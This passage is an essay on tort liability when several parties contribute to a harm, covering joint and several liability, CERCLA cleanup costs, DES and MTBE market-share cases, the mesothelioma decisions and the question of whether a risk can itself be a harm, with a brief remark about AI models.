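The figures are in millions of dollars. Those for track D are based on an assumed threshold of 50%. Those for track E are based on the assumption that half the loss is economic, such as medical bills and lost income, and that B and C cover A's part of this half in proportion to their fault. B and C each pay only their own share of the other half, which is for pain and suffering.

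Under Track D, the only firm above the threshold here is A, which has no money, so the victim is no better off than under several liability. Thresholds also work badly when there are many contributors. If ten firms are equally at fault, each has a 10% share, so a 50% threshold would make none of them liable for the whole loss.

State laws now vary widely. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven states with pure joint and several liability, 29 with a modified form and 14 with pure several liability. Kennedys lists fifteen jurisdictions with pure joint and several liability, while the Empire Center puts roughly half the states in the pure several group. The counts probably differ because many states mix the rules. New York, for example, makes even minor wrongdoers liable for all of a victim's economic losses, but usually limits them to their own share of the damages for pain and suffering.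 In car accidents, they are liable for all of both. In New Jersey and Pennsylvania, the threshold for full liability is 60% of the fault.

A West Virginia law of 2005 tried to protect both victims and defendants. According to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability*, defendants with 30% of the fault or less initially owed only their own share. If the victim was still unpaid after six months, the court could reallocate the missing money to defendants who had at least 10% of the fault and were more at fault than the victim. Under this law, the court could have reallocated money to both B and C.

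South Carolina has also narrowed joint liability for claims arising after 1 January 2026, as Cozen O'Connor's *South Carolina's New Tort Reform and Liquor Liability Law* (2025) explains. A defendant with less than half the fault can no longer be held jointly liable for gross negligence, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability Reform*. Such a defendant can still be held jointly liable for wilful, reckless or intentional conduct.

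Liability for acting in concert has survived better than liability for indivisible harm. Even ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that would abolish joint and several liability, keeps it for people who deliberately pursue a common plan to commit an intentional tort. That exception wouldn't cover competitors who each take careless risks without agreeing to.

### Hazardous waste

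A federal hazardous waste law, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), contains a much harsher version of the rule. It makes four groups strictly liable for cleaning up a contaminated site: its present owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the waste arrived, those who arranged for the disposal, and the transporters who chose the site. The government can order any of them to clean up the site or pay for the work, so a landowner who spilled nothing can be made to pay the entire cost.

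CERCLA doesn't require joint and several liability in every case. In *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp.* (1983), Judge Carl Rubin held that courts should decide whether to impose it using ordinary common-law principles, and the federal appeals courts adopted this approach. A liable party must pay the whole bill unless it proves that there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) shows how much proof is enough. From 1960 Brown & Bryant distributed farm chemicals from a site in Arvin, California, and it later expanded onto a neighbouring plot leased from two railway companies. Chemicals leaked into the soil and groundwater, and by 1989 the company was insolvent. The state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the cleanup by 1998, and they sued the railways and Shell, which had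 supplied some of the chemicals.

The trial judge got little help with dividing the costs, because the railways denied all responsibility and the governments insisted that the harm was indivisible. The judge worked out the railways' share from three figures. Their plot made up 19% of the site's area. Brown & Bryant had leased it for 13 years, about 45% of the time it was in business. The two chemicals that had caused significant pollution from that plot accounted for about two thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up. The judge then added half again to allow for errors:

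0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 6%

6% × 1.5 = 9%

An appeals court rejected this calculation because area and time don't measure pollution. It held the railways and Shell jointly and severally liable for everything. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the railways' 9% share. The worst pollution came from an unlined sump and pond at the far end of the site, and the evidence showed that spills on the railways' plot had caused no more than 10% of the contamination. The Court acknowledged that the two-thirds figure had less support. But without that figure and the margin for error, the calculation gives 0.19 × 0.45, or 8.6%, which also rounds to 9%.

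After *Burlington Northern*, a party seeking to divide its liability still has the burden of proof, but it can meet that burden with a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm. A court can't reduce what a party owes the government just because the full bill seems unfair. It can consider fairness later, when the liable parties bring contribution claims against each other.

The Court also held that Shell owed nothing because, although it knew that some of its product would spill during deliveries, it had not intended to dispose of any. Justice Ginsburg dissented on this point because Shell had required its distributors to store the chemical in bulk and had specified the equipment for transferring it, and some spilled at every delivery. With Shell released and Brown & Bryant insolvent, the governments bore 91% of the costs, about $7.3 million of the first $8 million. Goodwin's *Supreme Court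 Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), a law firm's alert to clients, called the decision "a stark shift away from joint and several liability" under the Act.

The calculation worked because the judge could measure land, years and chemicals. The damage to the car at the mountain lookout can't be divided that way. The car went over the edge once, and no measurement of the three people's pushes would show who caused which part of the damage.

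### Does the rule make firms more careful?

*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) showed that under perfect information, a negligence rule leads all potential wrongdoers to take efficient care, whether or not those who pay can claim contribution from the others. If everyone expects the others to be careful, each avoids liability by being careful too. There are then no damages to divide, so the rules for dividing them don't affect anyone's behaviour.

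Kornhauser and Revesz compare joint and several liability with several liability in a model of two firms, Row and Column, that dump waste at the same landfill. Each extra load does more damage than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the damage in millions of dollars is the square of the total number of loads. A firm's first load saves it $12 million, and the next four save it $10 million, $8 million, $4 million and $1 million. Further loads save nothing. Society does best when each firm dumps two loads, which together cause $16 million of damage.

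Suppose Column considers a third load, which would save it $8 million but raise the damage by $9 million, to $25 million. Under negligence with joint and several liability, Row has met the standard of care and owes nothing, so Column owes the full $9 million and decides against the extra load. Under several liability, Column pays only in proportion to its waste, which is three of the five loads. It therefore owes three fifths of the extra damage, or $5.4 million, and goes ahead. In this model, negligence works well only when combined with joint and several liability.

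Strict liability is different, because both firms have to pay even if they are careful. If they divide the damage in proportion to their waste, a third load from Column raises Column's bill from $8 million to $15 million and Row's from $8 million to $10 million. Column saves $8 million by dumping that load and pays only $7 million more, so it dumps too much. Joint and several liability doesn't change this result as long as both firms are solvent. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a solution by Miceli and Segerson, in which each firm pays for all the damage that its waste adds. At two loads each, the firms would owe $12 million apiece, or $24 million in total for $16 million of damage.

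The comparison changes when one contributor is insolvent. Suppose Row has no assets and therefore dumps five loads, beyond which dumping would save it nothing more. Column has to use the landfill at least once and is strictly liable. Under joint and several liability, a wealthy Column would have to pay for all the damage, so it would dump just one load, which is best for society given what Row does. Under several liability, Column would pay only for its own share of the damage, so it would dump two loads.

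But if Column has only $30 million, joint and several liability makes things worse. A single load would bring the total damage to $36 million, which is more than Column owns. Column would lose everything whether it dumped one load or five, so it dumps five. Under several liability, two loads would cost it $14 million, so it would still have assets to protect and would stop there. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too.

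| Column's assets | Loads under joint and several liability | Loads under several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Under $27 million | 5 | 5 |
| $27 million to $59 million | 5 | 2 |
| Over $59 million | 1 | 2 |

The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen for the illustration, but Kornhauser and Revesz found the same pattern. Neither rule is always better once firms can go bankrupt, and they report that the same is true under negligence. The domino effect depends on one firm's solvency affecting the other's, and they note that it disappears in a model by Watts where the two are independent. When Column is too poor to pay even its own share, both rules fail, and Column dumps as much as Row does.

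## Who pays when nobody knows whose product did the harm?

Joint and several liability normally helps only victims who can show who caused their loss. That can be impossible when many companies sold the same dangerous product and only one of them made the item that did the damage.

### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

The two hunters and the untraceable pellet come from a California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948). According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the defendants had identical shotguns and ammunition and fired at the same bird at the same moment. A pellet from one of the guns hit the plaintiff in the eye. The California court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both jointly and severally liable for all of it.

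A common justification for shifting the burden of proof to defendants is that they usually know more about an accident than the victim does, and the threat of liability makes them disclose what they know. But the hunters apparently knew no more than the man who was shot, as Justice Mosk pointed out in the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). He relied instead on the unfairness of letting two careless hunters escape liability while a blameless victim went uncompensated.

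Judith Sindell developed a malignant bladder tumour and blamed DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. DES could cause cancer in daughters exposed before birth, but only after at least ten or twelve years, when it was usually too late to find out whose pills the mother had taken. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and pharmacists often dispensed whichever brand they had in stock. Sindell sued eleven companies. The trial court dismissed her case because she could not say which of them had made her mother's pills.

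The rule from *Summers* did not cover Sindell's case. One of the two hunters had certainly fired the shot, but Sindell's appeal concerned only five of the 200 drug companies. If all 200 were equally likely to have made the pills, there was a 97.5% chance that none of the five had.

Sindell also argued that the companies had acted in concert, like the racing drivers in *Bierczynski*, because they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The court saw no common plan to skip tests or warnings. Companies in every industry learn from their competitors, and if that were enough, almost any manufacturer could be liable for every defective product its competitors sold. Using the same formula didn't show a common plan either, because the official US compendium of drugs specified it.

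Another possibility was industry-wide liability, an idea from a 1972 federal case about blasting caps. Caps had injured 13 children in 12 explosions, and the children could not identify the maker of each cap. The six manufacturers they sued made up almost the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The court reasoned that these companies jointly controlled the risk, so the burden of proof could shift to them if the children showed that one of the six had made the caps. It also warned that the same treatment might be unreasonable in an industry of countless small producers. Mosk declined to extend the idea to 200 drug companies. They had not delegated safety to an association, and the Food and Drug Administration closely controlled their testing and labels.

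### Paying by market share

Mosk solved this by counting sales instead of companies. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was a 90% chance that one of them had made her mother's pills. The court held that a plaintiff who sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the product can shift the burden of proof to them. Each company must then pay its market share of the damages unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

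The rule makes more sense over many cases than in any one of them. Suppose a drug injures 1,000 people, each of whom loses $1 million, and nobody can tell which company made the pills that any of them took. A company with 30% of the market probably caused about 300 of the injuries, or $300 million of harm. If it pays 30% of each person's loss, its total bill is also $300 million. Each payment is the wrong amount, because the company should have paid that person either everything or nothing, but the total is about right.

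Justice Richardson, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that a company might have to pay even when it had very probably played no part in the injury. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that a company that did not injure one woman had injured another, so the problem was "a mere matching of plaintiffs and defendants". Richardson replied that tort law had required that matching for over a century. He was right about any single case, but the majority's reasoning works only if most victims sue and most companies pay under similar rules.

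Richardson also expected the companies that Californians could sue to bear the whole loss, even if they had sold much less than the whole supply. He thought the rule favoured DES victims over ordinary ones, because someone whose injurer is known but bankrupt may collect nothing, while a DES victim could choose among the members of an industry. The government had approved DES, and the cancers appeared a generation later. He worried that companies might hold back useful new drugs if they were liable for effects that nobody could have foreseen, and he wanted the legislature to decide.

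### When some of the makers are missing

Richardson complained that nobody knew what a "substantial" share was. A law review article that the court discussed had suggested 75% to 80%, but Mosk refused to set a figure. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985), Mosk ruled for the California Supreme Court that a 10% share was too small. Squibb was allegedly the second-largest seller of DES in the country, but there was still a 90% chance that another company had made the pills.

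The question of who bears the missing shares came up in the California Supreme Court's *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). The court held unanimously that each company owes only its own share. A plaintiff who sues companies with 70% of the market therefore collects 70% of her loss. The court also refused to "inflate" the shares, which would have meant scaling them up until they totalled 100%. Suppose the plaintiff's loss is $1 million and one of the companies she sues has 10% of the market:

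| Rule | Company with 10% of the market owes | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability (*Brown*) | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Inflated shares | about $143,000 | $1 million |
| Joint and several liability | up to $1 million, less any contribution | $1 million |

*Brown* answers Richardson's complaint that companies within reach of California's courts would pay for everyone else. The victim instead loses the shares of any companies that have closed or gone bankrupt, or that are beyond the court's jurisdiction. The decision also deals with much of the worry about new medicines, because the court held that the maker of a properly prepared drug need only warn of dangers that it knew about or that science could reasonably have revealed at the time.

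Washington's highest court had chosen a different compromise in 1984, as the New York Court of Appeals explains. Companies that cannot clear themselves start with equal shares, and each may prove that its real share was smaller. Suppose five companies remain, each starting with 20%. If two of them prove shares of 5% and 10%, the other three divide the remaining 85% and owe about 28.3% each. The victim collects her full loss because the companies that cannot prove their sales cover the shortfall. But if all five prove their shares, the court does not increase any of them, and the victim may again collect less than her full loss.

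### Liability without a link to the victim

Market shares were hard to establish. In California the parties spent years trying to define smaller markets before national sales proved the most workable measure. New York had nearly 500 DES cases pending by 1989, and in *Hymowitz* its highest court adopted the national market from the start. Chief Judge Wachtler conceded that national shares would not match the harm each company had done in New York. He instead based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large, which comes close to charging companies for risk itself.

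The court also refused to excuse a company that could prove it had not made the plaintiff's pills, if it had sold DES for use in pregnancy. Wachtler thought a company would get a windfall if it escaped liability because its pills were easier to recognise or because it sold only to certain pharmacies. Judge Mollen, who dissented in part, noted that no other state with a similar rule had gone so far. He would have excused any company that could clear itself and made the others jointly and severally liable. Wachtler replied that a small company could then owe full damages for every DES injury in the state simply because its pills had an unremarkable shape.

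Wachtler's own rule can overcharge companies too. Suppose a drug injures 1,000 people, and one company sold 20% of it, always as bright red pills. The 200 people injured by red pills remember the colour and sue that company in the ordinary way for their full losses. The other 800 cannot identify who made their pills, but the company still owes 20% of their losses. That is equivalent to another 160 injuries, so the company pays for 360 in total, although it caused only 200.

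In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's highest court adopted a risk-contribution rule, under which each company pays in proportion to the risk it created for the individual plaintiff. Market share is only one piece of evidence, and a company can still clear itself. The plaintiff must prove that the product was dangerous and caused the injury, and that the defendant was negligent in making or marketing it, according to JURIST's *WI Supreme Court extends risk theory to lead paint manufacturers* (2005). Wachtler considered this the most refined approach, but he did not want juries to reassess scores of companies in hundreds of cases.

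Some courts, including those of Missouri and Iowa, gave no new remedy to DES victims who could not identify the drug's maker. Florida adopted a form of market-share liability for DES, and Hawaii applied one to a blood product. The New Hampshire Supreme Court (2015) described both decisions when it was considering whether to apply market-share liability to petrol.

### Petrol in New Hampshire's groundwater

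MTBE is a petrol additive that reduces air pollution but spreads quickly through groundwater. Petrol containing it was on sale throughout New Hampshire from 1995 to 2006. In 2003 the State sued several suppliers, refiners and chemical manufacturers, and all of them except Exxon settled before the trial. As the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *State v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2015) recounts, the jury put the total damages at $816,768,018. This included about $142 million for past clean-up, $218 million for 228 high-risk sites, $306 million for testing drinking-water wells and $151 million for treating contaminated ones. The jury found that Exxon had 28.94% of the state's petrol market, so Exxon owed:

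$816.8 million × 0.2894 ≈ $236.4 million

The State had already received $90 million in settlements, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *State Prevails on $236 Million MtBE Decision Before the NH Supreme Court* (2015). Adding the $236 million judgment brings the total to about $326 million before interest, or 40% of the damages the jury found.

Exxon argued that the State could trace petrol back to the wholesale suppliers. The trial judge called this irrelevant, because different companies' petrol mixed at nearly every stage of distribution and nobody could trace it after a leak. The mixing also changes what a market share measures. A DES company with a 30% share had a 30% chance of having supplied the pills that injured a particular woman. Much of New Hampshire's contamination probably came from several companies' petrol at once, so Exxon's 28.94% share was closer to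 an estimate of how much it physically contributed. The judge in *Burlington Northern* similarly used area and time to work out the railways' share.

Exxon also attacked how the State estimated the damage. Its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2016), which asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, called the trial a "Trial by Formula", the phrase the Court had used when it rejected a similar method in a class action against Wal-Mart. By Exxon's account, the State's expert started with a study of 100 wells in the four counties that had joined a federal clean-fuel programme. Two of the wells had too much MTBE. He applied that rate to about 150,000 wells and got 2,975 contaminated ones. In samples from the rest of the state, four of 177 wells were contaminated, which led to an estimate of 2,568 more. The expert had thus extrapolated from six known wells to 5,543 unidentified ones, and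 he added 287 that nobody had dug yet. Exxon said it could not defend itself over wells the State never identified, for instance by showing that a particular service station had spilled the fuel.

The samples look small. By a standard statistical calculation, two contaminated wells in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, or from fewer than 400 wells to more than 10,000. But the New Hampshire Supreme Court noted that the State also had evidence about 1,584 specific sites with known leaks, and that Exxon did not argue on appeal that the expert evidence was unreliable. The trial judge thought that testing every well would take longer than anyone then alive would live. The number of contaminated wells also mattered mainly for the $151 million treatment bill, which was less than a fifth of the total.

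The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2016. *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds $236 Million Verdict Against ExxonMobil for MTBE Contamination* (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2016) has a misleading title, because the Court did not rule on whether the lower court's decision was correct.

### Why lead paint is harder

The American Law Institute lists six factors for courts to weigh before they divide liability by market share. Three concern the harm: whether it took a long time to appear, whether the product clearly caused it, and whether anything else could have done so. The others are whether the product is generic, whether the victim cannot discover whose product it was, and whether the sales figures are good enough. The New Hampshire trial judge found that every factor except the delay favoured the State.

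It matters whether a product is generic because equal sales imply equal harm only if each unit is equally dangerous. AI models would rarely meet that condition because their abilities and safeguards differ. Suppose two companies each sell half of a product, but one company's version is three times as toxic. If liability followed market share, each company would pay for half the loss, although the more toxic version probably caused 75% of the harm.

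Lead paint tests most of these conditions. Steven Thomas, born in 1990, suffered lead poisoning as a small child in Milwaukee and blamed the paint in two houses built in 1900 and 1905. Chemical tests ruled out two other lead pigments, which left white lead carbonate, but he could not tell which company had made it. The trial judge dismissed his claim against the pigment makers, for reasons set out in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Mallett*. A mother takes DES during a nine-month pregnancy, but these walls could have been painted at any time in nearly a century. DES caused a rare cancer, while lead poisoning can come from many products. Lead pigments varied, and paint manufacturers used them in different amounts. The pigment makers also had no control over the finished paint or how landlords looked after it. Thomas already had a remedy against his landlords, too, and settlements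 with two of their insurers came to about $324,000.

In 2005 Wisconsin's highest court nevertheless extended the risk-contribution rule to makers of white lead carbonate. The pigment came in three chemical forms, but Thomas's toxicologist considered them equally harmful. A dissenting justice, quoted by National Review, objected that companies could be liable "for a product they may or may not have produced", based on conduct that might be more than 100 years old.

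The long period is a serious problem for market shares. Suppose a company sold 60% of all lead pigment until 1920 and none afterwards, and half of all sales took place before 1920. Its share for the whole period is 30%, but the chance that it supplied the pigment in a particular coat of paint is 60% if the pigment was sold before 1920 and zero if it was sold later. Over thousands of houses, 30% might still be a fair share of the total, but only if older paint poisoned as many children as newer paint did.

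Pennsylvania's highest court declined in 1997 to apply market-share liability to lead paint, but recognised that another case might need the rule. Wisconsin's legislature effectively overruled *Thomas* in 2011, according to Foley's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint* (2021). Hamilton Consulting, a lobbying firm, reports that the legislature also tried to apply the new law to older claims, but that the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this would violate the state's constitution.

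Some older claims therefore survived, but in 2021 the Seventh Circuit reversed a $6 million verdict because the rule in *Thomas* covered only pigment makers. The defendants had at various times made both the pigment and paint containing it. A practical reason to treat paint makers differently is that they chose how much pigment to use, so two companies with equal paint sales could have put very different amounts of lead on people's walls.

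## Can the law charge for risk itself?

The New York court in *Hymowitz* made drug companies pay for the risk they had created for the public, but only people whom DES had injured could collect. Charging for risk can mean dividing a real loss according to the probability that each party caused it (proportionate liability for risk), or making someone pay for a danger that has not hurt anyone. English judges divided real losses by probability in asbestos cases until Parliament intervened. Courts have been much more reluctant to award money for a danger alone.

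### One disease, several employers

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that almost always comes from inhaling asbestos. Breathing more fibres raises the risk of the disease, but the disease is an indivisible harm. The first malignant cell typically appears at least 30 years after exposure, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), by which time many employers have closed.

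In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords considered the cases of three men with mesothelioma. One of them, Mr Matthews, had worked for a few weeks in a factory that made asbestos pipes and for years near asbestos-lagged boilers at a cement company. He had also breathed asbestos in an earlier job, but he could no longer sue that employer. Nobody could tell which job had given him cancer. The Court of Appeal had applied the but-for test and rejected all three claims.

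The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that decision and held that a worker could recover from any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham pointed out that an employer could otherwise escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people whom earlier employers had exposed.

The judges in *Fairchild* left open how much each employer should pay, because nobody argued the point. If the employers' wrong was causing the cancer, each owed the full loss, as with any indivisible harm, but each might owe only part of it if the wrong was just creating the risk.

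### Dividing a death by probability

The House of Lords returned to the question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), which dealt with three more deaths. Mr Patterson had worked for four employers that wrongfully exposed him to asbestos. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure, were insolvent, as were their insurers. Mr Murray's family sued five employers that together accounted for 42.5% of his exposure. The other employers that had exposed him had neither money nor insurance. Mr Barker had exposed himself to asbestos for part of the time, as a self-employed plasterer.

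A majority of the court held that each employer owed only its share of the risk. If risk was proportional to the length of exposure, Mr Patterson's family would collect £16,780 for a loss of £100,000, and Mr Murray's would collect £42,500 for the same loss. Under joint and several liability, each family would have collected the full £100,000.

Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the employers were liable for creating a risk, so the risk was the damage they had done. Unlike a death, that damage could be divided among them, because "chances are infinitely divisible". He compared the employers to people buying different numbers of raffle tickets. He also thought the division was fair because these employers had only possibly caused the harm, whereas someone who did cause a harm has no reason to pay less because others caused it too.

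Lord Rodger, who had sat in *Fairchild*, dissented and accused the majority of rewriting it. He noted that even Corus's barrister accepted that the damage was the disease, and he recalled an earlier judge's scorn for the idea that each of two dogs had half killed a sheep. In his view, the defendants wanted to divide the damages only because so many other employers and insurers had gone bankrupt. Elsewhere in the law, a solvent defendant who is 5% to blame for a fatal accident pays for the whole loss, and he saw no reason to treat asbestos victims worse.

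Baroness Hale agreed with Rodger that the damage was the cancer, but voted with the majority. No one had shown that any particular employer caused the disease, so she thought it fair for each to pay according to its contribution to the risk. Her reasoning is easier to defend because it doesn't require risk to be a kind of damage. Hoffmann's raffle analogy works before the draw, but afterwards one ticket has won and the others are worthless. Hoffmann himself had written in an earlier case that everything has a determinate cause, even if nobody knows what it is. On that view, an employer's fibres either helped to cause Mr Barker's cancer or did not, and the percentages describe only what the court knew.

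### Parliament restores full liability

*Barker* dismayed trade unions, and the government added a clause to a bill already going through Parliament, as Medical Law Monitor reported. The bill became law on 25 July 2006, less than twelve weeks after the judgment. Under section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Compensation Act 2006*, anyone liable for wrongfully exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos owes the whole loss, jointly and severally with any others who are liable. Parliament also made the section apply as if it had always been in force, and let people who had settled in the weeks after *Barker* ask a court to change the terms.

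This result would follow if the wrong were the disease, but Parliament didn't say that it was. The section covers a defendant who is liable for increasing a risk "or for any other reason". Parliament also kept some division by risk. An employer that pays the victim can claim contribution from the others, and courts normally divide the bill by length of exposure. Solvent employers, rather than victims, now bore the shares that couldn't be recovered from other employers.

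*Sienkiewicz* shows how much difference this can make. Enid Costello's asbestos exposure at work added 18% to what she would have inhaled from the ordinary air. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the probability that her employer caused the disease was 18/118, or about 15%. The employer would have paid nothing under the but-for test and about 15% of the loss under *Barker*. Under the Act it was liable for the whole loss, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that liability. The employer could not seek a contribution from anyone, because the rest of the asbestos came from the general environment.

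The Act covers only mesothelioma. In 2016 the Court of Appeal applied *Fairchild* to a man with lung cancer caused by asbestos. As the At Work Partnership explains, each employer owed only its own portion of the damages, so the claimant could recover only part of them. English law therefore still divides liability by risk for at least one other disease.

### What firms pay in the long run

*Barker* and the Act mainly concern fairness between victims and employers. Shavell's *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985) looks instead at how such rules affect the care firms take.

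Suppose 100 people living near a factory develop a certain cancer each year, and each loses £1 million. The factory causes 30 of the cases, natural causes account for the other 70, and no test can tell them apart. The chance that the factory caused any given victim's cancer is 30%, so every claim fails under the more-likely-than-not rule. The factory does £30 million of harm a year and pays nothing. If it caused 70 of the 100 cases instead, it would have to pay for all 100.

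| | Factory causing 30 of 100 cases | Factory causing 70 of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it does | 30 | 70 |
| Pays under the more-likely-than-not rule | 0 | 100 |
| Pays if any material increase in risk brings full liability | 100 | 100 |
| Pays under proportionate liability | 30 | 70 |

Only proportionate liability makes each factory pay for the harm it does, which affects its decisions. Suppose the first factory could buy a filter for £12 million a year that would prevent 20 of its 30 cases. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the filter would save it nothing. Under proportionate liability, the filter would cut its annual bill by £20 million, from £30 million to £10 million (10/80 of the losses of the remaining 80 victims), so the factory would buy it.

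The reasoning resembles market-share liability, but it also works when some of the harm has a natural cause. The rule compensates people less accurately than it deters firms. The 30 people whom the factory made ill receive only £300,000 each, and 70 people whom it never harmed receive the same amount.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of the probability. If experts put the factory's share at 20% instead of 30%, the factory underpays by a third, whereas under the more-likely-than-not rule an error matters only if it moves the estimate across 50%. This is one reason the judges in *Barker* limited their rule. They refused to extend it to cases like that of a baby who went blind after a doctor negligently gave him too much oxygen, because four other conditions might have caused the blindness in quite different ways. Lord Scott thought working out each possible cause's share of the risk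 would be nearly impossible.

### Is a risk itself a harm?

Every rule described so far requires someone to be ill before anyone pays. If a risk is itself a harm, there is no obvious reason to wait for the illness.

English courts have sometimes awarded damages for the loss of a chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman recovered damages because the organiser of a beauty contest had deprived her of a chance of winning. But in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to treat a lost chance of survival the same way. A doctor had negligently told a patient that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He recovered nothing for that reduction, partly because a ruling in his favour would have changed the whole law of medical negligence.

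Philosophers disagree too. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have an interest in not being at risk, so a serious risk leaves them worse off even if they escape injury. Oberdiek (2009), in *Towards a Right Against Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on someone reduces their freedom, whether or not it leads to an injury. For example, someone who sets a hidden trap on a path takes away a safe route, even if nobody steps on the trap.

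Perry (1995, *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility*) argues against treating risk as damage. A person who breathes asbestos and lives to 90 in good health may have been frightened or paid for tests, but it is hard to say what else they lost. The size of a risk also depends on how the person is described. Suppose 1% of a factory's workers develop a disease, but the rate is 3% among smokers and 0.5% among everyone else. A smoker's risk is 1% as a worker and 3% as a smoker, and adding more facts would change the figure again. If the risk were a separate injury, like a broken arm, its size should not depend on which facts the experts included.

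Perry's view seems to explain better what a victim has lost, while Oberdiek's explains better why it can be wrong to endanger people who come to no harm. The two are compatible, since conduct can be wrong without causing a loss that money should repair. Hoffmann's position in *Barker* is harder to defend. He treated the risk as the damage but let people claim only once they had the disease. Rodger found this inconsistent, and Corus's barrister had avoided arguing that the risk was the damage because he feared it would lead to claims by healthy people.

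### Paying before anyone falls ill

That fear has a practical basis. Suppose a leak gives 10,000 people an extra 1% chance of a cancer that would cost each victim $1 million. Paying everyone for the risk would cost $100 million, the same as waiting and compensating the 100 people likely to fall ill. But each person would receive $10,000, which is far too little for those who fall ill and a windfall for everyone else. The courts would also have to handle a hundred times as many claims and stop people from collecting again when they fell ill.

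American courts have been more willing to award damages for medical monitoring, meaning regular tests to catch a disease early. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), 339 people in New Jersey sued over a municipal landfill that had polluted their well water. The state's highest court upheld about $8.2 million for future check-ups, but refused damages for the increased risk of illness because nobody had quantified that risk. Monitoring avoids much of the philosophical dispute, since even someone who never falls ill has to pay for the tests.

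Charging for risk itself still leaves the problem of how many people could claim. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), a pipefitter with no symptoms had breathed asbestos for about an hour each working day for three years. His experts put his added risk of dying from a related disease at between 1% and 5%, and he wanted $950 a year for 36 years of check-ups, or $34,200. The US Supreme Court refused to award the money as an ordinary lump sum under the federal law on railway workers' injuries. It observed that tens of millions of people might have been exposed to substances that could justify monitoring. If ten million of them each received $34,200, the total would be $342 billion.

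The law could also make contributors pay to remove the danger. In *"Market Share Recovery for Risk" as a Preemptive Remedy for Childhood Lead Poisoning*, Swenson (1993) proposed that the owners of houses with lead paint should recover the cost of removing it before any child was poisoned. The paint's makers would divide the cost by market share. The main legal obstacle was a rule that tort law does not compensate buyers whose product merely disappoints them. Minnesota's courts had already avoided this rule in asbestos cases. The insulation resisted fire as intended, but it also endangered everyone in the building, so the owner could claim the cost of removing it even though nobody was ill.

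A court can award removal costs using a builder's estimate, without forecasting how many people will fall ill. Swenson also argued that removal would be relatively cheap for the manufacturers, but the article's figures only partly support this. Estimates put the yearly cost of lead poisoning in Minnesota's three largest cities at $11.5 million to $13.1 million. Treating all the lead-painted housing built before 1950 in the Twin Cities could cost more than $2 billion, which is over 150 times that yearly cost. Treating only the homes where the paint was deteriorating would cost about $220 million, or 17 to 19 times the yearly cost. The yearly estimates may be too low, but treating only the deteriorating homes still looks much easier to justify.

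### Orders against threatened harm

Lawyers call an injunction against threatened harm a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". The traditional standard is strict. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), an English paper maker feared that a heap of chemical waste upstream would ruin the river water he used. The judge said the paper maker had to prove an imminent danger of very substantial damage. He dismissed the case but left the paper maker free to sue again if the danger became real.

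The Illinois Supreme Court took a firmer line in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying hazardous waste above an abandoned coal mine, and experts warned that the ground might sink and release it. The court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. In a separate opinion, Justice Ryan said that the more severe the potential harm, the lower the probability a court should require before it acts.

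Ryan's approach matters a lot when many actors share a risk. Suppose someone sues the ten firms whose independent 1% risks make an aggregate risk of 9.6%. If the court requires the harm to be probable, all ten can carry on. Under Ryan's approach, a 9.6% chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster might justify an order against all of them, much as Judge Kellogg thought one injunction could cover 26 mills. But someone still has to discover the danger in time and persuade a judge that the estimate is sound.

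### When nobody is left to sue

Mrs Fairchild and Mrs Fox sued as widows after mesothelioma had killed their husbands. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue, judge the claim or pay damages. Dividing the damages by probability would not help, because no court could award them and each firm would therefore pay nothing.

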